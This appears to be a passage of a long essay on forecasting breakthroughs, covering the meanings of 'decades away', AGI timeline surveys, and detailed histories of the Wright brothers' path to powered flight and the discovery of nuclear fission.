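# Technologies that seemed decades away shortly before they arrived, and what they show about forecasting breakthroughs

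## What it means to say a breakthrough is decades away

At a banquet in Paris on 5 November 1908, Wilbur Wright accepted the gold medal of the Aéro-Club de France and confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers made their first powered flights in 1903. *Predictions*, a collection of sayings about flight from Great Aviation Quotes, has the fullest wording of his remark. *Wilbur and Orville Wright*, a day-by-day chronology from the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, confirms the banquet and the medal but not the words.

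The remark is one of the best-known misses in technological forecasting. People tell similar stories about the nuclear chain reaction, and these stories have become part of the argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Some writers take them as a warning that experts can be close to a breakthrough and still think it is decades away. Others answer that people remember the striking misses and forget the many technologies that experts correctly called distant. Judging either argument requires knowing what a speaker who says "fifty years" is claiming.

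### Four meanings of "fifty years"

The most exact meaning of "decades away" is a median forecast, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. A median does not determine the chance of arrival in the next few years. Suppose one forecaster thinks a machine has the same chance of arriving in every year to come, about 1.4 percent (the constant-hazard model). The median is then fifty years, but the chance of arrival is 2.7 percent within two years and 6.7 percent within five. Another forecaster thinks the machine needs fifty years of work, give or take ten. That median is also fifty years, but the chance of arrival within five years is almost zero. Arrival in year two would be an unlikely event under the first forecast, but it would show that the second was badly wrong.

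Surveys of AI researchers contain the same ambiguity. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the researchers' combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence had a median of 2060, with a 1.2 percent chance by 2025 and 5 percent by 2030. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers a similar question in autumn 2023 and got a median of 2047, with a 10 percent chance by 2027. The medians are thirteen years apart, but the 2023 survey's chance for the next four years is about eight times the 2019 survey's chance for the next six. Grace and colleagues averaged their respondents' probability curves, so the 10 percent may come largely from a minority who thought the event was close.

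Some medians also assume that the technology will eventually arrive, a condition that is easy to omit when repeating them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, with 25 percent by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065, all assuming it happens. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term probability forecasts, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption and an 80 percent chance that the assumption holds. Their overall chance of arrival by 2047 is therefore roughly 40 percent, and their unconditional median is some years later.

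"Fifty years" can also refer to the average, or mean, wait, which is usually longer than the median because a breakthrough can't arrive before today but can arrive very late, and the very late cases pull the average up. For the gambler, the median is fifty years and the mean is about seventy-two. Averaging different people's forecasts has the same effect. In an early-2010s survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), respondents could name any year up to 5000 as the date by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, so a journalist reporting "the average expert view" could have moved the date by four decades by choosing the mean instead of the median.

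A forecast of "decades" often isn't based on probabilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that researchers who call AGI decades away are estimating how long it would take to build with the tools they have now. Even if that estimate is accurate, AGI could arrive sooner because the tools improve in the meantime. Yudkowsky suggests that by 2017 a single graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. The evidence for that figure is thin (he asked people on Twitter, and their most common answer matched his own impression), but his argument depends only on tools improving quickly.

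The last meaning is barely a forecast. "Fifty years" may be a polite way of admitting "I do not see how to do it". Yudkowsky holds that not seeing how to do it feels the same whether the event is fifty years off or two, and that the feeling changes only when the event is very close. He bases this on his reading of history and reports no measurements. He also accepts that some people said powered flight was decades away when it was, and that they were right without knowing any more than the people who were wrong. If that is what a speaker means, a listener can learn a good deal from the number about what the speaker knows, but very little about when the breakthrough will come.

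Even a careful respondent's forecast depends partly on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. They asked the other half for the chance of reaching it within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 years away when they named chances. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, and they gave the two equal weight.

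### The test of arrival

A forecast can be judged right or wrong only against a stated test. In this report, "arrival" means the first public or documented demonstration that meets such a test, not wide use.

Several flights could count as the first. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader left the ground in a steam-powered machine, but only for a brief hop that he couldn't sustain or control. On 14 December 1903 Wilbur Wright took off from a track laid down the side of a hill and stayed up for three and a half seconds. Three days later Orville flew for twelve seconds from level ground, and the brothers counted this as the first flight. In *How We Made The First Flight*, Orville explained that the machine had raised itself by its own power, had gone forward without losing speed, and had landed "at a point as high as that from which it started". The last condition excludes Wilbur's downhill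 attempt and other people's earlier hops from ramps. Orville published this definition in 1913, after rivals had made their own claims, and it closely fits what the brothers achieved. The US Army, as a buyer, set a different test. Its contract of February 1908 required a machine that could carry two men at 40 miles an hour, and that September Orville stayed up for more than an hour in the trials.

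Flight, then, arrived in 1890, 1903 or 1908, depending on the test, and Wilbur's prediction of fifty years was wrong by all of them. The choice of test matters far more for AI. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do so in every *occupation*. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, but they suggest that people asked about occupations may have imagined employers actually replacing their workers, even though the wording concerned only what machines could do. A forecaster thinking of wide use will sound far more conservative than one thinking of a first demonstration, even though the two may agree about the technology.

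### Insiders and outsiders

The meaning of "decades away" also depends on whether the speaker is an insider, who works on the leading project or sees its results, or an outsider, who may be an expert but does neither. After the Wrights' long flights of 1905, a report in Scientific American noted that many people had found it incredible that a flying machine could operate for nearly six months near a large city "without the fact becoming generally known". The brothers had refused to make a statement and had named only a few witnesses. An engineer who said in those months that flight was decades away was mistaken about the present. Better judgment of the future would not have corrected that mistake, though seeing the flights in Ohio might have.

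Yudkowsky argues more generally from this difference that the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people in a field know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Their failure to see a way forward is therefore weak evidence that nobody sees one. A reader who thought AI was further off replied beneath the essay that this is technically true but not probabilistic enough, since the lack of a published way forward is still some evidence. That seems fair, though the strength of this evidence depends on how openly a field publishes.

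Insiders can also misjudge how far away a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright did so in 1901, when few people were closer to the problem of flight. An insider's mistake is more interesting than an outsider's because it can't be explained by ignorance of recent developments.

### Impossible, distant and soon

People misjudge technologies in three ways, which stories about them often conflate. One is to think the technology impossible. In May 1782 the astronomer Joseph de Lalande wrote in the *Journal de Paris* that man could not rise into the air and float there, because he would need wings of tremendous size. The next year the Montgolfier brothers built the hot-air balloon, which had no wings and which Embry-Riddle's *History of Aircraft & Aviation* describes as the first recorded vehicle to carry people in sustained flight. Lalande had ruled out one design and concluded that none could work.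 *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the general point that to prove a technology will not happen, one must show that every possible configuration fails, including those that nobody has yet imagined. As its title suggests, the paper is not optimistic, and it warns against concluding that forecasters should simply lean towards success.

Others have argued that something is impossible because past attempts failed. The French author de Marles declared in 1847 that "the fruitlessness of a thousand attempts" had shown that no machine could lift itself by its own power. Failed attempts are evidence that a problem is hard with the means of the day, but they reveal little about what would be possible with a lighter engine.

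Wilbur Wright, by contrast, misjudged the date but thought flight was possible, so he kept building gliders. Someone who believed it was impossible would have had no reason to work on it.

The remaining mistake is to expect a technology too soon. Sir George Cayley, the English pioneer of aeronautics, wrote in 1809 that he felt "perfectly confident" that flight would soon carry families and their goods more safely than ships, at 20 to 100 miles an hour. He was right that it could be done, but roughly a century too early. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* gives the modern example of Elon Musk, who from 2015 onwards repeatedly said full self-driving was a year or two away. The same forecaster can err in both directions. Neil Armstrong told Congress in 1969 that people predict too much for the next year and far too little for the next ten, and Great Aviation Quotes traces a similar maxim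 to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1965.

### Hindsight and the written record

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was, once it is known. One cause, according to Yudkowsky, is that a reader who knows the outcome also knows which facts to notice and interprets each in only one way. People at the time faced many more facts, and each could be interpreted in several ways.

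The printed record of Wilbur Wright's 1901 lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, includes an introduction by the engineer Octave Chanute. He reported that the weight of gas engines had come down to between 12½ and 15 pounds per horsepower and that the important problem left was stability. He concluded that there was "some hope" that man would eventually fly, "for some limited purposes at least", though his report now sounds as if flight was close.

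Wilbur Wright's letter to the Smithsonian Institution of 30 May 1899 can be misread in the same way. He wrote that human flight was "possible and practicable", but he did not predict when it would arrive. He hoped only to add his "mite" to help "the future worker who will attain final success", and at the time he seems to have expected that worker to be somebody else.

A letter, lecture or newspaper from before the event is better evidence than a later memory, because its author did not know the outcome and could not adjust the story to fit it. Wilbur's figure of fifty years is a recollection. He gave it seven years later at a banquet in his honour, where a story about his own bad prophecy would have pleased the audience. He had no obvious reason to invent it, but he may have turned a discouraged remark into a round number. We also can't tell from the number alone whether he meant a median,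 a guess at the work remaining, or only that he was discouraged.

Five questions help make these cases comparable. Who forecast what, and what counted as arrival? What did the forecasters know at the time, and were they insiders or outsiders? What signs existed before the event, and which documents recorded them? Did anyone read those signs correctly, and on what grounds? What closed the gap between the forecast and the event? The answer to the last question might be a new idea, better tools, a lot of money, or only the news reaching someone who had not heard it.

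## Powered flight, 1899 to 1908

### What Wilbur Wright said in 1901

Wilbur Wright's failed 1901 prediction about human flight, which Eliezer Yudkowsky later cited in the debate about AI, survives in three versions, none of them from that year. In his 1908 Paris speech, Wilbur said he had predicted that flight was fifty years away. Today in Science History's *Wilbur Wright Quotes* has a second English wording, without a source, which ends differently but also gives fifty years.

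The best-known rival version comes from Kelly's *The Wright Brothers* (1943), the biography that Orville authorised. In it, Wilbur declares on the way home from that summer's glider trials that man would not fly within a thousand years. Orville corrected mistakes in the manuscript, so he presumably remembered something of the kind, but the conversation had taken place 42 years earlier. Wilbur wrote the third version himself, about a decade after the event according to the aviation magazine *Flying*. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes him as having predicted that "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime".

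"Fifty years" is the better attested figure. Wilbur gave it himself, seven years after the prediction, and it roughly matches his other account, "not within our lifetime", since he was 34 in 1901. The thousand years may be Orville's memory of an exaggeration Wilbur made in exasperation, and Mississippi State University suggests that the phrase grew as the story was retold, but Time has printed it as a plain prediction.

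It is harder to settle whether Wilbur was making a forecast at all, but it seems fairest to call his remark an estimate made in low spirits. Kelly describes a discouraged man who was ready to drop the experiments altogether. Wilbur's own account gives more of the reasoning. The brothers looked at the time and money they had spent, the progress they had made and the distance still to go, and considered their experiments a failure. This is a rough extrapolation that assumes the next few seasons would go like the last two. Wilbur attached no probability to it, and he was back at work on the problem within weeks.

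Wilbur also told the banquet that the shock had kept him from making any predictions since, which was not true. Early in 1908, in one of the letters published as *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. He noted with some satisfaction that, two years earlier, three rivals had predicted that someone in France would surpass the Wrights' feats within three months.

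### The missing lift

The gloom of 1901 had a technical cause. The brothers had sized their gliders from published data, and the gliders produced far less lift than the data implied. The formula they used, as NASA sets it out, was:

lift = k × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

Lift is in pounds, speed in miles an hour and area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, k, is the force of the air on a flat plate of one square foot moving face-on at one mile an hour. The lift coefficient is the fraction of that force that a given wing converts into lift at a given angle to the wind. The Wright brothers used 0.005 for k, a figure that went back to the eighteenth-century English engineer John Smeaton. They took the lift coefficient from a table by Otto Lilienthal, the German engineer and glider pilot who died after a crash in 1896. Culick (2003) infers in *The Wright Brothers*, a technical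 study of their methods, that they assumed a flying speed and then estimated the rest of the design.

The Wright brothers' 1900 glider had 165 square feet of wing and should have carried a man in a wind of 17 to 21 miles an hour. It needed a much stronger wind, and they got about two minutes of gliding instead of the hours of practice they had hoped for. For 1901 they built a machine with 290 square feet of wing and gave the wing the deeper curve on which Lilienthal had based his table. Kelly reports that it should have flown in a 17-mile-an-hour wind with its wings tilted up by only three degrees. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* reports that the machine developed about a third of the lift that Lilienthal's data predicted.

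By the formula, Smeaton's figure accounts for about half of this shortfall. Glider and pilot weighed about 240 pounds. With k at 0.005, a speed of 17 and an area of 290, the first three terms multiply to 419 pounds, so the design required a lift coefficient of about 0.57. The true value of k, which NASA derives from modern measurements, is 0.00327, and the brothers themselves settled on 0.0033. With 0.0033, the predicted lift falls from 240 pounds to 158. A third of the original prediction would be 80 pounds, so Smeaton's figure explains 82 of the 160 missing pounds. The wings still gave only about half the lift predicted with the corrected value.

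A modern test suggests that Smeaton's figure may explain a little less of the lost lift. Kochersberger, Ash and colleagues (2002), in *An Evaluation of the Wright 1901 Glider Using Full Scale Wind Tunnel Data*, tested a full-size reproduction of the glider. Their measurements imply only about 41 pounds of lift at the brothers' design speed and angle, in which case Smeaton's figure explains roughly two-fifths of the loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the reproduction had the flatter wings that the brothers adopted partway through the season. They also estimated that, whatever its angle, the glider needed an airspeed of at least about 20 miles an hour to carry a pilot, which was more than the wind it was designed for.

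Most of the remaining loss came from the shape of the wing. According to NASA, Lilienthal's table was right for his own wings but could not be applied to a wing with a very different outline. The 1901 wings were stubby, 22 feet across and seven feet from front to back, and the slot for the pilot cut the lower one into two even stubbier halves. Conditions at Kitty Hawk may also have misled the brothers. In a list of their conclusions, printed in the Aeronautical Journal as *Appendix C*, they noted that a large machine held still in the wind near the ground lifted much less than expected, and that the discrepancy seemed much smaller in gliding.

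Control also disappointed the Wrights. They steered by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose, but in 1901 that side sometimes dropped instead. Kelly explains that the steeper wing had more drag, so it slowed down and lost more lift than the steeper angle had added. On 9 August Wilbur went through the front of the machine and hurt his nose and eye.

None of this meant that flight was fifty years away. Part of the trouble was a wrong number, and a better one was already in print. On 6 October 1901 Wilbur Wright wrote to Chanute that Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had measured values around two-thirds of Smeaton's, and that the Weather Bureau and another experimenter, Dines, had found similar values. Published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and Lilienthal and the Wrights had used the highest. But a careful reader in 1901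 could not easily tell which to trust. In a deposition that appears in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur recalled that thousands of pages had been written on the science of flying and that probably ninety per cent of it was false.

### From the wind tunnel to the first flights

Chanute urged the brothers not to give up, and he invited Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago on 18 September. Wilbur said there that the accepted figures for air pressure contained serious errors. Back in Dayton, Orville worried that the errors might be their own, so he built a small wind tunnel from an old starch box and tested the claim for a day. The brothers then mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a wheel attached to a bicycle and rode it through still air. According to Lilienthal's table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at five degrees,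 but they balanced at eighteen.

That autumn they built a proper tunnel, a wooden box six feet long and sixteen inches square with a fan at one end. They made the balance inside it from bicycle-spoke wire and pieces of hacksaw blade. It compared the lift of a model wing with the force on a flat plate in the same stream of air. Speed and Smeaton's coefficient affect both forces equally, so they cancel, and the comparison gives the lift coefficient directly. According to Kelly, the brothers tested more than two hundred wing shapes in a little over two months, although NASA puts the number of models at over fifty. They learned that long, narrow wings lift better than stubby ones, and that the deep curves then popular were inefficient.

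The wind tunnel tests also corrected one of the Wrights' own mistakes. In October Wilbur had told Chanute he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously in error, but the tests showed that it was sound for the wing Lilienthal had measured.

The brothers stopped before Christmas and went back to selling bicycles, unsure whether they would build another glider. They built one in 1902, keeping the wing area about the same but increasing the span to 32 feet, which made it six times the depth of the wing instead of three. Kelly reports that the new machine was about twice as efficient as any earlier glider. In September and October they made more than a thousand glides, several of over 600 feet and some lasting more than a minute.

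The 1902 glider had a fixed vertical tail to stop the steeper wing from lagging. It worked except about one time in fifty, when the glider slid sideways into the sand. Orville worked out why during a sleepless night. If the pilot was slow to correct a tilt, the glider slipped towards its low wing, and the air then struck the tail from the wrong side and made the turn worse. Orville proposed making the tail movable, and Wilbur suggested linking it to the wing-twisting wires so the pilot would have one less control to manage. Culick considers control about all three axes the brothers' greatest technical achievement and argues that nobody else had recognised how much of that problem remained.

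Even then, Wilbur did not expect to fly at once. On 29 December 1902, according to Great Aviation Quotes, he wrote to a friend that the brothers were thinking of building a larger machine the next year and that, if all went well, "the next step will be to apply a motor". They had already written to about a dozen manufacturers asking for an engine of eight horsepower that weighed no more than 200 pounds. Most replied that they were too busy. Kelly suspects that some guessed what the engine was for and feared for their reputations.

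The Wrights and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, therefore built the engine themselves. With its accessories it weighed 170 pounds and gave sixteen horsepower for a few seconds, then about twelve. Orville admitted in Flying (1913) that they got less than half the power a motor of that size should have given. At twelve horsepower it weighed about 14 pounds per horsepower, within the 12½ to 15 that Chanute had reported in 1901. So an engine good enough for flight could already have been built when Wilbur made his prediction.

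The propellers were harder to design. The brothers had planned to borrow the theory of ships' propellers, but learned from library books that no such theory existed and that ships' propellers were designed by trial and error. That was impractical for them, so they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and spent months working out the theory themselves. They calculated that the propellers would produce 100 pounds of thrust at 305 turns a minute, and the measured figure was 302. The propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had managed.

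On 17 December 1903, only 28 months after the train ride home, the brothers made four flights from level ground into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour. Orville flew the first, covering 120 feet in 12 seconds. The next two covered roughly 175 feet in 12 seconds and 200 feet in 15. On the last, Wilbur flew 852 feet over the ground in 59 seconds, and nearly half a mile through the air because of the headwind.

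### The sceptics and the optimists

Several eminent outsiders had been at least as pessimistic as Wilbur, with less reason to be confident. In December 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society because he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation other than ballooning. He gave no date, and the passage people quote contains no argument. On December 24, 1897, the Washington Post declared it a fact that man can't fly, according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*.

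Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, argued in McClure's magazine in September 1901 that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place at will would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". In The Independent on 22 October 1903, he wrote that a man's weight might prove an insurmountable obstacle. He also argued that even a successful machine would stay up only by its speed, so a pilot who slowed down to land would fall "a dead mass".

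The Wrights had practical answers to these reasonable questions. A pilot can land at flying speed, close to the ground, and the brothers had already done so more than a thousand times. The weight problem needed lighter engines and better wings, not a new metal. Newcomb had identified real constraints but assumed that no combination of existing materials could meet them, as Lalande had done for the balloon. Joseph Le Conte, a professor of natural history, had reasoned the same way in 1888, arguing that no animal much above 50 pounds can fly, that no machine will be as efficient as an animal, and that a flying machine must weigh at least 300 pounds. His second premise was the weak one, since a machine with a petrol engine doesn't have to be as efficient as a bird.

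Langley's failures then seemed to prove the sceptics right. His full-sized piloted machine, funded by the War Department, fell into the Potomac on its first launch on 7 October 1903. Two days later the New York Times published an editorial, "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly", suggesting that mathematicians and mechanics might evolve a working machine in "from one million to ten million years". The number was a joke about evolution and should not be scored as a forecast, but the editorial's advice that such effort might be employed more profitably was serious. Orville noted in his diary the same day that he and Wilbur had begun assembling their machine.

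Langley failed again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The Times hoped that he would not waste any more of his time, and the War Department concluded that success would still take experts years of work. Langley's project was the most prominent in America, so outsiders had good reason to see its failure as bad news for flight, but they wrongly assumed that it was also the most advanced. The Wrights had spent four years on control, which most of their rivals had neglected in favour of machines that would balance themselves.

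Some forecasters were optimistic, and some of them were right. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that a successful aeroplane would fly and come home safely long before the year 2000, and "very probably before 1950". Wilbur named almost the same date that year, but as the earliest that flight would come, whereas Wells gave it as the latest likely date. Only this difference made Wells an optimist. Chanute was more guarded in 1894, when he called a successful flying machine "only dimly foreseen and nevertheless thought to be possible".

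By 1899, optimists had been predicting flight for over a century. In 1791 Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would soon carry a "flying chariot" through the air. Lord Byron supposed in 1822 that people would soon travel by air-vessel, and the balloonist John Wise told his readers in 1850 that their children would cross the globe at a hundred miles an hour. Victor Hugo thought in 1863 that flight needed only a small and relatively simple breakthrough. In 1890 a writer in The Engineer, a New York magazine, suggested that it would soon be time to try a flying machine. The editors added a note saying that readers had been told so "for at least a century" and that there was still nothing close to a flying machine.

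The editors were right about the record. A person who had dismissed every promise of imminent flight since 1790 would have been correct for more than a hundred years and wrong once. This doesn't vindicate Newcomb, who claimed to know why flight would not work, but it makes the ordinary sceptic of 1900 look less foolish. People had wrongly predicted flight "soon" for so long that another such prediction carried almost no information. By then, though, the prediction had better evidence behind it, because engines were lighter, experimenters had measured wings, and men had glided.

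Optimists could also misjudge what aircraft would be used for. Thirteen days after the first flights, Chanute presented a paper predicting that flying machines would be fast and useful for sport but were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He reasoned that weight grows faster than wing area as a machine gets larger, an argument similar to Le Conte's.

### Disbelief until 1908

Five local men watched the flights of 17 December, but much of the world took little notice. Three years later, in a 1906 book of forecasts subtitled *The Expectations of an Optimist*, T. Baron Russell still treated flight as a future possibility, allowing that airships might be a sort of vast toy within the next hundred years.

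The Wrights were partly responsible. They wanted to sell the machine before anyone could copy it, so they would not show it in public without a contract. A letter in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* records that in the autumn of 1905 they offered it to the French government for a million francs, payable only after a flight of at least 50 kilometres within an hour before official witnesses. The buyer risked no money, but officials had to take the claim seriously enough to sign first. The US Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification refused to, replying on 27 October 1905 that it would take no further action until someone produced a machine shown "by actual operation" to fly level and carry an operator. By then the brothers had been making long flights near Dayton.

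Because the Wrights refused to demonstrate their aircraft, their honest claim looked much like a fraudulent one from a distance. Flight had a long history of false announcements, and Wilbur himself remembered that people used it as "the standard of impossibility". The easiest way to check the claim was to ask. After a Paris newspaper printed the Wrights' account of their 1905 flights, Frank Lahm of the Aéro-Club de France cabled a relative in America, whose family made enquiries. Few people went to that trouble. French aviators also had ambitions of their own, which gave them a reason to doubt the Wrights. When Henry Farman made a flight in October 1907, Ernest Archdeacon told the Aéro-Club, in remarks quoted with *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, that the famous Wright brothers "may claim all they wish".

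Wilbur Wright's public flights at Le Mans in August 1908 ended the argument. One spectator wrote in *Wilbur Wright*, a memorial article, that he had come to see for himself what he, "like others, had hitherto doubted". Air & Space's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird* attributes the doubts to years of secrecy and says the flights in France removed them. Five days after the Paris banquet, Wright told Chanute that the French seemed to be making up for lost time after their "former abuse".

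### What an observer could have read in 1902

In 1902, engineers could learn more about progress toward flight from technical publications than from newspapers. The Western Society of Engineers printed Wilbur's Chicago lecture, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, in December 1901. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*, abstracts appeared in *Engineering Magazine* and *Scientific American* the following February. The Smithsonian reprinted the lecture in its annual report. It showed that two brothers were controlling the largest glider anyone had flown and that they suspected errors in the standard tables, although Wilbur had cut his harshest criticism of them before publication.

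In the lecture, Wilbur also gave a reason to expect quick progress. He estimated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years of trials. If so little practice had brought gliding that far, a machine that let pilots practice for hours at a time might bring it much further. Most rivals had put their money into engines, and hardly anyone had yet worked seriously on learning to fly.

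With Chanute's engine figures, the same reader could have tested Newcomb's claim about a new metal or force. The Wrights reported gliding down slopes of about one foot in six, which implies that drag was about a sixth of the weight. A 600-pound machine would then need 100 pounds of thrust, or 6.7 horsepower at 25 miles an hour. If the propeller wasted half the power, the engine would need to produce about 13 horsepower. At 15 pounds per horsepower it would weigh 200 pounds, leaving 400 for the pilot and the rest of the machine. This estimate is optimistic, because in the modern wind tunnel the 1901 glider's lift was only 3.9 times its drag. At that ratio the engine would weigh about 300 pounds, leaving barely enough for everything else. Even so, the calculation would have shown that flight needed better wings and propellers, which experiment could provide, rather than an undiscovered force.

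The evidence would not have given a date for powered flight. Only the Wright brothers and a few correspondents had the strongest evidence, the wind tunnel tables and the thousand glides of autumn 1902. One of those correspondents, Chanute, had followed other inventors' attempts for years. After visiting the camp in November 1903, he called the new machine "the most promising attempt at flight that has yet been made". He was right, and the machine flew less than a month later.

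## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

In 1933 nobody knew nuclear physics better than Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. On 11 September that year he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine". A team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

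### What Rutherford called moonshine

How wrong Rutherford was depends on his exact words, which survive in several versions. The Times quoted him as calling the bombardment of atoms "a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how scientists reacted to the discovery of fission, quotes a version that covers only "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In a 1939 biography he goes much further, saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to make it pay. *Reminiscences* (1968), by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, reprints that passage in an editors' note.

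The remark was correct about the experiments of the day. In 1932 John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, two of Rutherford's colleagues, had fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. But protons and nuclei repel each other because both are positively charged, and Rutherford later put the number of successful hits at one proton in a hundred million. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used about six million times as much energy as it released. Ernest Lawrence, who was building particle accelerators at Berkeley, told reporters that this was "purely a matter of marksmanship". He was more hopeful than Rutherford, but the method never produced useful power.

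In a 2011 Physics in Perspective article, in a passage quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian John Jenkin argued that Rutherford's dismissals were "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon that he saw coming. Some of the evidence fits this interpretation. In 1916 Rutherford said publicly that he hoped nobody would learn to release atomic energy until mankind could live in peace. Badash and colleagues report that around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence.

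Other evidence counts against Jenkin's view that Rutherford was trying to hide the prospect of atomic energy. *The Power of the Atom*, a 1923 report, shows that Rutherford was already telling newspapers he doubted whether anyone could harness atomic energy. He also privately reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In a public lecture in January 1936, he said that the neutron opened up "new possibilities" if someone could find a way to produce slow neutrons in quantity using little energy. He is unlikely to have told an audience about the method that later worked if he had wanted to hide the prospect of atomic energy.

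The usual story that the greatest expert declared nuclear energy impossible therefore needs correcting, though probably not in the way Jenkin proposed. Rutherford was right about the one method he knew. If the biography quotes him accurately, he then extended his verdict to methods nobody had yet thought of, which was the mistake Lalande made about the balloon.

### Szilard's chain reaction without an element

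Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in the London newspapers. He recalled around 1960 that he was thinking about it while waiting for a traffic light at Southampton Row, and that an idea came to him as he crossed the street. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had identified only the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. The reaction would also produce its own neutrons, so it would not require firing a hundred million particles for each hit.

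The idea may not have come to Szilard so quickly. According to Badash and colleagues, he first visited Rutherford with a plan for a chain reaction of charged particles. Rutherford knew how rarely such particles hit anything, and Szilard told a friend that he had been "thrown out" of the office. Badash and colleagues suggest that the meeting may have turned his thoughts to neutrons. He began filing for patents in March 1934 and later assigned the one on the chain reaction to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

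He still had no element that would work. He suspected beryllium because its published mass implied that it could break up and release a neutron, but the calculation also used the published mass of helium, which was wrong. He then proposed to test all ninety-two elements, which he thought would cost £2,000. The chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann tried but failed to raise the money.

Other physicists disagreed about whether atomic energy was possible, and the most famous were not the most accurate. In 1934 a Pittsburgh newspaper reported Albert Einstein's doubts under the headline "Atom Energy Hope is Spiked by Einstein". Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". The Russian theorist Lev Landau gave no date when he discussed the question in 1934, but he correctly described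 the reaction that was needed. He said that charged particles would not work, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

By then the reaction was already taking place in laboratories. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium nuclei by bombarding them with neutrons, but mistook the new radioactive substances they produced for elements heavier than uranium. Over the next few years chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify as many as sixteen of these substances and assigned ten of them to elements heavier than uranium. In four decades of experiments nobody had seen a nucleus lose anything larger than a helium nucleus, so hardly anyone considered that one might break in half. For more than four years, leading specialists misread published evidence that pointed to a way of releasing nuclear energy.

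In 1938 Szilard tested indium, the last element he had hopes for, and found that neutrons did not split it. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element with little more than half the atomic weight of uranium. On 26 January 1939 Szilard sent a telegram cancelling his letter. His years of failed experiments had given him good reason to doubt the elements he had tried, but no reason to rule out a process he had not imagined.

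### Fission and the multiplication factor

Hahn and Strassmann were so surprised by their results that they said "a series of unusual coincidences" might explain them. Lise Meitner, Hahn's longtime collaborator, who had escaped to Sweden, worked out what had happened over Christmas with her nephew Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An extra neutron makes it wobble and stretch, and the electrical repulsion between its two ends pushes them apart until it splits. They calculated that each split, or fission, released about 200 million electronvolts, while the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

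Physicists changed their minds quickly. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer argued on paper that fission could not happen. A few hours later, he saw the electrical pulses from splitting uranium on a colleague's oscilloscope. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about bombs.

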